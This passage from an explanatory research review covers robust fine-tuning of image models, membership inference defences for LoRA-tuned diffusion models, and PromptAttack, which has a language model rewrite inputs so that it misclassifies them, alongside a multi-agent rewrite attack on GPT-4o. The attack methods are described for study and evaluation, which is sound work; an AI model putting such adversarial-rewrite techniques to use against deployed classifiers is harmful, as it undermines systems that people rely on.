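Here i and j are two random style changes. The method computes pᵢ(x) by applying change i to the image x and attacking the result. It then measures the adversarial image's similarity to the original and to the restyled image, each relative to the same similarities for the rest of the batch, and multiplies the two figures. The penalty is zero if the product is the same under both style changes for every image. Training minimises the ACL loss plus half of this penalty and half of Mitrovic's version, which leaves out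 the attack.

The causal picture is a simplification. Recolouring a car doesn't change what it is, but colour helps to distinguish bird species, and a tight crop can remove the subject from the image.

The table compares models with and without AIR. "Adversarial linear" means that Xu and colleagues trained the linear classifier on attacked images.

| Data and fine-tuning | Method | Standard accuracy, without → with AIR | Robust accuracy, without → with AIR |
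|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, linear | ACL | 78.27% → 80.03% | 37.39% → 38.89% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial linear | DynACL | 72.90% → 77.42% | 45.65% → 46.01% |
| CIFAR-10, full | DynACL | 81.86% → 82.14% | 50.52% → 50.60% |
| STL-10, linear | DynACL | 69.59% → 72.30% | 46.49% → 47.66% |
| From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, adversarial linear | ACL | 28.58% → 36.10% | 11.09% → 13.30% |

AIR's gains were mostly in standard accuracy, and they were largest when the model was transferred to a new dataset. With full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the gain in robustness almost disappeared. The paper's error margins come from repeating the fine-tuning three times and do not measure variation between pre-training runs, so the smallest gains may be due to chance.

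Xu and colleagues also tested common corruptions such as blur and noise. They reported consistent improvements, but there was at least one exception. When they transferred DynACL from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 with adversarial linear fine-tuning, AIR lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.3 points at all three levels of corruption.

### AutoLoRa

A developer with a robust pre-trained model still has to fine-tune it without losing its robustness. The usual method combines a natural objective for unaltered images with an adversarial objective for attacked images, much like the two objectives in TRADES.

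Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*, found that the two objectives often pull the model's weights in different directions. They measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they conflict. On a dataset of textures, the similarity was very low, but it was somewhat higher for TWINS, the best earlier method, which was also more robust. This fits their explanation that the conflict reduces robustness, but a comparison of two methods cannot show that it is the cause.

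Their remedy uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which normally freezes a model's weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the rank is 8, B and A together have 16,000 entries, compared with a million in W.

*AutoLoRa* trains W as well, but on a different objective. Unaltered images pass through W + BA, and their loss changes only B, A and the final classifier. Adversarial images pass through W alone. The full loss for an image x with label y is

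λ₁ · CE( f_{W+BA}(x), y ) + (1 − λ₁) · CE( f_W(x̃), y ) + λ₂ · KL( f_W(x̃), f_{W+BA}(x) )

CE is the ordinary classification loss, and KL measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The last term trains the main model to give the same predictions for attacked images as the LoRA branch gives for unaltered ones. The developer discards the branch after training, so it doesn't slow the finished model.

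The weights λ₁ and λ₂ adjust automatically during training. If a is the branch's accuracy on unaltered training images, then λ₁ = 1 − a and λ₂ = 6a. At 40% accuracy they are 0.6 and 2.4, and at 90% they are 0.1 and 5.4. Training therefore concentrates on unaltered images first and shifts towards robustness as the teacher improves. The learning rate starts at 0.01 and halves when progress on attacked validation images stalls, a rule adapted from AutoAttack. The paper calls the method "parameter-free", but it still has fixed settings, such as the rank and the factor of 6. Developers do not have to tune these for each task, whereas TWINS does require tuning for each task.

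The tests used networks of two sizes, both adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet. The table shows the change relative to TWINS in percentage points, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

| Task | ResNet-18, robust | ResNet-18, standard | ResNet-50, robust | ResNet-50, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +1.06 | −1.07 | +0.27 | +0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | +2.03 | −0.93 | +1.13 | +0.68 |
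| Textures | +1.04 | −0.35 | +1.71 | −0.87 |
| Dog breeds | +1.40 | −0.16 | +3.03 | −1.31 |
| Bird species | +0.67 | −0.62 | +0.69 | −0.81 |
| Caltech-256 (varied objects) | +0.77 | −1.06 | +0.36 | +0.44 |

Robust accuracy rose in all twelve comparisons, by 1.2 points on average, but standard accuracy fell in nine, so some of the gain may have come from giving up standard accuracy. The largest gain, on dog breeds, raised robust accuracy only from 14.41% to 17.44%. For every method, Xu and colleagues reported the version of the model that did best on attacked test images, which probably makes all the robust accuracies slightly too high.

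The gain must come from the separate branch or the new loss, not the automatic learning rate. Adding the automatic learning rate to TWINS left robust accuracy under PGD about the same or slightly lower. The method also needs a robust model to start from. On textures, robust accuracy under PGD was 27.34% with a robust pre-trained model and 9.63% with an ordinary one.

A broader comparison suggests that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is hard to avoid. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, found it consistently when they tested seven fine-tuning methods on six datasets. Light methods such as BitFit, which trains only the network's bias terms (the constants added in its layers), worked well on simple datasets, while methods that changed the attention layers did better on harder ones.

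Other researchers have since combined LoRA with adversarial training. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) freezes the original weights of CLIP, a model that links images and text, and trains only the LoRA matrices on adversarial images. *A Low-Rank Defense Method for Adversarial Attack on Diffusion Models* (2026) is closer to *AutoLoRa* because it gives an image generator separate LoRA branches for clean and attacked images, with a learned balance between the two.

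### Private LoRA for image generators

People often use LoRA to teach an image generator a new subject from a small private collection of images. A membership inference attack tests whether a particular image was in that collection. If a hospital fine-tuned a generator on scans of patients with a rare disease, a successful attack could reveal someone's diagnosis. The attack works because a model usually has a lower loss on images it was trained on.

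Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Low-Rank Adaptation against Membership Inference Attacks for Latent Diffusion Models*, treated this as another min-max problem. During fine-tuning, a small network plays the attacker and learns to tell training images from other images by their loss. The generator learns to produce good images while making the attacker fail. Luo and colleagues tried two ways of combining these aims:

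- Sum: minimise L + λG
- Ratio: minimise L / (1 − λG)

L is the generator's ordinary loss. G, which measures the attacker's success, is 0 for a perfect attacker and about −0.69 for one that guesses at random. The main experiments set λ to 0.05. If L is 0.1, reducing a perfect attacker to guessing lowers the sum from 0.1 to 0.065, but lowers the ratio only from 0.1 to 0.097. Training can therefore lower the sum considerably by confusing the attacker, even if the images get worse.

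On a set of Pokémon pictures, the attacker did little better than guessing with both the sum and the ratio, but the sum badly degraded the generated images. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far generated images differ statistically from the training images, was 0.20 with ordinary LoRA, 2.10 with the sum and 0.32 with the ratio (lower is better).

Luo and colleagues argue that the ratio makes training more stable by limiting how sharply the loss can curve. A simpler explanation may be that the ratio gives the privacy term very little weight. In their measurements, it multiplies that term's gradient by only 0.002 on average. A sum with a much smaller λ might work nearly as well, but they tested the sum only with λ = 0.05.

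The next table compares ordinary LoRA with the ratio version. An attacker who guessed would be right about half the time.

| Training images | Attacker right, LoRA | Attacker right, private LoRA | FID, LoRA | FID, private LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | 82.3% | 52.0% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Celebrity faces | 87.8% | 48.8% | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Animal faces | 88.2% | 56.0% | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 80.4% | 46.1% | 0.37 | 0.72 |

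The defence worked well against this attack but reduced image quality, raising FID by 15% on celebrity faces and almost doubling it on MS-COCO. Training on the Pokémon set took about 20 hours instead of 16.

Luo and colleagues designed the defence against attackers who look at the loss, and it gave weaker protection against an attacker who used the model's gradients. That attacker was still right 63.5% of the time on the Pokémon set, down from 92.4%. Some people can also remain exposed even when an attack does poorly on average. On a set of 200 celebrity photographs, an attacker who wrongly flagged 5% of images from outside the training set could still identify 17.3% of the training images, down from 81.3%. The paper does not compare the method with differential privacy, which adds noise during training and gives a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single item.

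*Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, lists the ratio version as an effective defence that keeps image quality high, but attacks have improved since the original tests. *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (2025) and *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (2026) present new attacks on fine-tuned image generators and include Pokémon pictures in their tests. The second paper's attack runs the generator's noise-removal step up to 2,064 times per image. The 63.5% figure is therefore best read as a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve.

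Research on language models suggests that LoRA sometimes protects privacy without any special training. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured attacks by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attacker. The AUC was 0.850 with full fine-tuning and 0.528 with LoRA at rank 256. *JUMP* (2026) found a similar pattern, with AUCs of 0.938 for full fine-tuning and 0.512 to 0.675 for LoRA, depending on its size.

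Luo and colleagues saw no such benefit on the Pokémon set, where the attacker was right 82.3% of the time with LoRA and 80.4% with full fine-tuning. Training length may explain the difference. *JUMP* made four passes through its data, while Luo and colleagues made 400 passes through 400 pictures, which gives even a small LoRA module many chances to memorise them.

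## Language models: self-generated attacks and mislabelled preferences

PGD doesn't work directly on text, because a letter or word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. PGD also needs access to a model's internals, which the owners of commercial language models rarely give to outsiders. In *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems with PromptAttack, which prompts the language model under attack to write the adversarial example.

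PromptAttack tests models on classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review or deciding whether two questions mean the same thing or whether one statement follows from another. Unlike a jailbreak, it does not try to make the model produce harmful content.

### How PromptAttack works

The request to the model has three parts. It gives the original sentence with its correct label, then asks for a new sentence that keeps the meaning but that the model would classify differently, and finally names one permitted kind of edit. There are nine kinds:

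- Characters: misspell up to two words, change up to two letters, or add up to two characters at the end.
- Words: replace up to two words with synonyms, delete up to two unimportant words, or add up to two neutral ones.
- Whole sentence: add a meaningless username at the end, paraphrase the sentence, or change its grammatical structure.

The researchers then give the new sentence to the same model as an ordinary classification task. In one example, a reviewer joked that the only exciting part of a film was getting to leave at the end. GPT-3.5 classified the review as negative, but switched to positive when the attack added a smiley.

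A model's rewrite may change the meaning of a sentence despite the instruction to keep it, so Xu and colleagues filter the results. Character and word edits may change at most 15% of the words. Every rewrite must also reach a BERTScore of about 0.93, a measure that compares two sentences using a language model's representations of their words and gives 1 for a perfect match. If a rewrite fails the filter, the attack uses the original sentence.

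The full version of PromptAttack tries all nine edits, with five examples of each in the request, and succeeds if any edit both passes the filter and fools the model. As before, the attack success rate counts only the inputs the model originally classified correctly. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 sentences correctly. The attack produces rewrites that fool it on 60 of the 90, but for 15 of those 60, the filter rejects every rewrite that fooled the model. The attack success rate is then 45 out of 90, or 50%.

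### Results on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

Xu and colleagues compared PromptAttack with two fixed sets of adversarial examples, both derived from GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. Other researchers built the first, AdvGLUE, in 2021 by attacking BERT-family models, which are much smaller than today's language models. The second, AdvGLUE++, dates from 2023 and came from attacks on open models such as Alpaca and Vicuna. The table shows attack success rates on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

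| Task | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | PromptAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 33.04% | 5.24% | 75.23% |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 14.76% | 8.68% | 39.61% |
| Does one statement follow from another? (MNLI, matched) | 25.30% | 6.73% | 45.97% |
| The same, with other kinds of text (MNLI, mismatched) | 34.79% | 10.05% | 44.10% |
| The same, with news articles (RTE) | 23.12% | 4.17% | 36.12% |
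| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 22.03% | 4.95% | 49.00% |
| Average | 25.51% | 6.64% | 48.34% |

PromptAttack had a large advantage because it tried nine edits against the model it was attacking, while the AdvGLUE examples came from attacks on older models. Each edit alone succeeded only 3% to 17% of the time on average. If the nine edits had succeeded independently, their combined success rate would have been about 70%. It was 48%, which suggests that several edits tend to work on the same vulnerable sentences.

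Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 on adversarial examples that Llama 2 7B had written against itself. These fooled GPT-3.5 38.15% of the time, still well above AdvGLUE's 25.51%, although the attack could again use whichever of the nine variants worked.

The comparison with AdvGLUE++ depends heavily on the filter. The 15% limit on changed words removed most of the successful AdvGLUE++ examples, but PromptAttack's whole-sentence edits were exempt from it. With no filter on either, AdvGLUE++ averaged 39.23% and PromptAttack 59.15%. Xu and colleagues estimated that PromptAttack took 2 seconds per input, compared with 50 for AdvGLUE and 330 for AdvGLUE++.

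The Llama 2 results are harder to interpret. Without examples in the attack request, PromptAttack succeeded 50.82% of the time on the 7B model and 63.20% on the 13B model. But on the question-answering task, the 7B figure was only 5% to 7% when the classification prompt had no examples and 83% to 88% when it had some, so the reported average of 45.62% is far from both. Adding examples to the attack request also backfired on this model, which copied their layout, including an arrow between the old and new sentences, and the filter then rejected many of the results.

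Simple defences did little to protect GPT-3.5. On the sentiment task, adding a few examples to the classification prompt lowered the attack's success rate from 76.98% to 71.62%, but asking the model to reason step by step raised it to 85.74%. A filter that rejected unlikely-looking text barely changed the average success rate.

The biggest doubt is whether the rewritten sentences kept their meaning. The final ICLR paper reports no check by human readers. In one of its examples, the attack added the word "exhilarating" to a complaint that a film was an endurance challenge. A person might reasonably call the new sentence positive, in which case the model made no mistake. An automatic similarity score can easily miss such a change in meaning, since one added word changes the score very little.

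This doubt matters most for the sentiment result, the highest in the table. The two most successful edits on that task were changing the sentence structure (48.87%) and paraphrasing (39.18%), which give the model the most freedom to change the tone.

### Newer models

PromptAttack has been much less effective against newer models. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) ran its full version on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B with the filter switched off, which should have made it stronger, but it succeeded at most 1.15% of the time. However, the models were given different tasks (recognising spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news), so the drop may be due to the tasks as well as to better models.

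The same models were still easy to fool with a more adaptive attack. In Sultana and colleagues' method, one language model explains why the target model classified a text correctly, a second plans how to change the classification, a third rewrites the text and a fourth checks that the meaning is similar. If the attack fails, they repeat the process for up to eight rounds. The attack succeeded against GPT-4o 47% to 97% of the time, depending on the dataset. A model's resistance to PromptAttack is therefore weak evidence that it is robust, just as a weak version of PGD can make an image classifier look safer than it is. However, these success rates depend on a language model's judgement of meaning. In a simpler version of the attack, Llama 3 gave high similarity scores to rewrites that kept only fragments of the original.

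Two benchmarks test decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that small edits to the form of a text "barely move" one such model, Jev, but *DecisionRobust* (2026) found Jev more vulnerable. Like PromptAttack, *DecisionRobust* counts an attack as successful if any of several altered versions works. It then checks whether the correct label still applies to the altered text. On 50 film reviews, attacks designed for Jev fooled it 93.9% of the time before the label check and 73.5% after it. The same altered reviews fooled five other models 65% to 78% of the time before the check and 17% to 39% after it.

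These results show that a label check can remove between a fifth and three-quarters of the apparent successes on this kind of task. They came from different attacks on different models, so they don't establish how many of PromptAttack's successes on GPT-3.5 were genuine.

### Preference training and swapped labels

The second language model paper is about training data. Developers often train a language model on human preferences to make its answers more helpful and less harmful. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which then scores the language model's answers during further training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly, with the loss

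ℓ_DPO = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ) ] )

Here y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one, π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and π_ref is the same probability before this training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. If the expression inside σ is 0.5 for a correctly labelled pair, the loss is 0.47. If the labels are swapped, the expression becomes −0.5 and the loss rises to 0.97, so training pushes the model harder towards the answer that should have been rejected.

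Swapped labels are common in real preference datasets. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports error rates of up to 40%. *RE-PO*, from ICLR 2026, attributes errors to annotators' mistakes, differences in expertise, inconsistent instructions and deliberate sabotage.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that when fewer than 30% of preferences are mislabelled, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowers performance by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase can lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45%, but did harm at 50%, where the labels are random.

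*Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents PerpCorrect, a method intended to find and correct wrong labels. Some of the same researchers had earlier added wrong labels on purpose in NoiLIn to improve adversarial training.

### Perplexity and the difference score

Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. For a text of t tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

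PPL = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after seeing the tokens before it. If a three-token text has probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

A model that has learned people's preferences should usually give good answers a lower perplexity than bad ones. PerpCorrect therefore calculates a difference score for each pair:

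PPLDiff = log PPL(prompt and chosen answer) − log PPL(prompt and rejected answer)

A high score suggests that the labels are swapped. Suppose a user asks what to do about a child who has swallowed a battery. One answer is to go to hospital at once, and the other is to wait. The annotator preferred the first, but the dataset lists the second as chosen. If the model gives the hospital answer a perplexity of 6 and the other 10, the score is log 10 − log 6 = 0.51. With the correct labels, it would be −0.51.

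The score is useful only if the model has already partly learned the preferences. Before any preference training, the scores of correct and swapped pairs overlapped almost completely. Even the chat versions of popular models, which their developers had trained to be helpful, had average scores close to zero on four public preference datasets. PerpCorrect therefore trains a separate model, the surrogate, to compute the scores.

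### How PerpCorrect corrects the labels

PerpCorrect first trains a surrogate model with DPO on about 50 preference pairs that people have checked. The surrogate then scores every pair in the noisy dataset, and the method fits two bell curves to the scores, one for correctly labelled pairs and one for pairs with swapped labels.

At first the two curves overlap a lot. To separate them, PerpCorrect keeps the labels of pairs with very low scores, swaps the labels of pairs with very high scores, and adds both groups to the surrogate's training data. It repeats this for several rounds, adding about 2% more of the dataset each time.

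The point where the curves cross becomes the threshold for swapping labels. If the curves have means of −μ and μ, the same standard deviation s, and a share ε of the pairs is swapped, they cross at

threshold = s² · log( (1−ε)/ε ) / 2μ

With μ = 1, s = 0.7 and ε = 20%, the threshold is 0.34. The pair about the battery scores 0.51, so PerpCorrect swaps its labels back. The threshold is above zero because most pairs are correct, so changing a label requires some evidence that it is wrong. The method still makes mistakes where the curves overlap. In this example, it would wrongly swap about 2.2% of all pairs and miss another 3.5%, leaving an error rate of about 5.7%, down from 20%. PerpCorrect estimates this remaining error in each round and keeps the version of the dataset with the lowest estimate. A developer can then train the final model on that version with DPO or another method.

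The paper's printed algorithm has the threshold test backwards, so it would swap the pairs with low scores. The definition of the score and the paper's plots make clear that it is meant to swap the pairs with high scores.

### Results by noise level

Kong and colleagues swapped the labels of randomly chosen pairs in Golden HH, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, and trained Llama 2 7B on the result. They compared PerpCorrect with ordinary DPO and two methods that adjust the loss instead of the data. One of these, cDPO, mixes in some of the loss for the opposite label. The other is rDPO, from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, which uses

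ℓ_rDPO = [ (1−ε) · ℓ_DPO(labels as given) − ε · ℓ_DPO(labels swapped) ] / (1−2ε)

Averaged over random label swaps, this equals the DPO loss on correct labels.

The table shows reward accuracy, which normally means the share of test pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Labels swapped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | PerpCorrect with DPO |
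|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.53% | 96.04% | 96.65% | 97.51% |
| 20% | 82.62% | 90.85% | 95.22% | 96.24% |
| 30% | 68.50% | 83.23% | 93.90% | 95.53% |
| 40% | 53.15% | 65.60% | 90.45% | 94.92% |

PerpCorrect kept almost all of its accuracy as more preferences were mislabelled, while DPO fell nearly to chance. PerpCorrect's lead over rDPO was much smaller, at about one point with 10% and 20% mislabelled, which is within or close to the variation between runs, and 4.5 points with 40%. Combining PerpCorrect with rDPO was slightly worse than rDPO alone at 10% and 20%, but 5.3 points better at 40%.

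rDPO may struggle with many labelling errors because its formula magnifies random variation. When 40% of the labels are wrong, the formula becomes three times the loss on the given labels minus twice the loss on the swapped ones. In tests with phi-2, a smaller model, the standard deviation of rDPO's accuracy rose from 0.3 points at 10% wrong labels to 7.8 points at 40%.

PerpCorrect had a clearer advantage on OASST1, a harder dataset of conversations with an assistant. With phi-2 and 40% of labels swapped, it reached 68.49%, compared with 52.42% for DPO and 45.20% for rDPO. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, PerpCorrect made no real difference when 10% of labels were swapped, but raised accuracy from 86.29% to 93.17% when 40% were.

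### Clean data and later methods

PerpCorrect depends on its small set of checked pairs. With 40% of labels swapped, accuracy was 81.40% with 10 checked pairs, 94.21% with 30, 95.43% with 50 and 96.04% with 200. Fifty pairs take little work to check, and cDPO and rDPO also use checked data to estimate the error rate. But Kong and colleagues don't report how well a model trained on the 50 checked pairs alone would do, so it's hard to tell how much the other 12,000 pairs contributed. PerpCorrect also doubled the total running time, from about 12 hours to 24.

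A more serious limitation is that every experiment swapped labels at random. Real annotators are more likely to make mistakes when two answers are close in quality, and those pairs have scores near the threshold. Annotators may also share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. If the people who check the clean pairs share it too, the surrogate will learn the bias as correct.

Other researchers have tried to work without checked pairs. *ROPO* (2024) weights each pair by its apparent quality and filters out suspect pairs, without an outside model. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* again adjusts the loss and learns directly from the noisy data.

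*PLC-DPO* (2026) is closer to PerpCorrect because it corrects the labels themselves, but unlike PerpCorrect, it can also treat a pair as a tie. When two answers are equally good, PerpCorrect must still label one as chosen and the other as rejected, so the final model learns to prefer one even though people have no preference between them.
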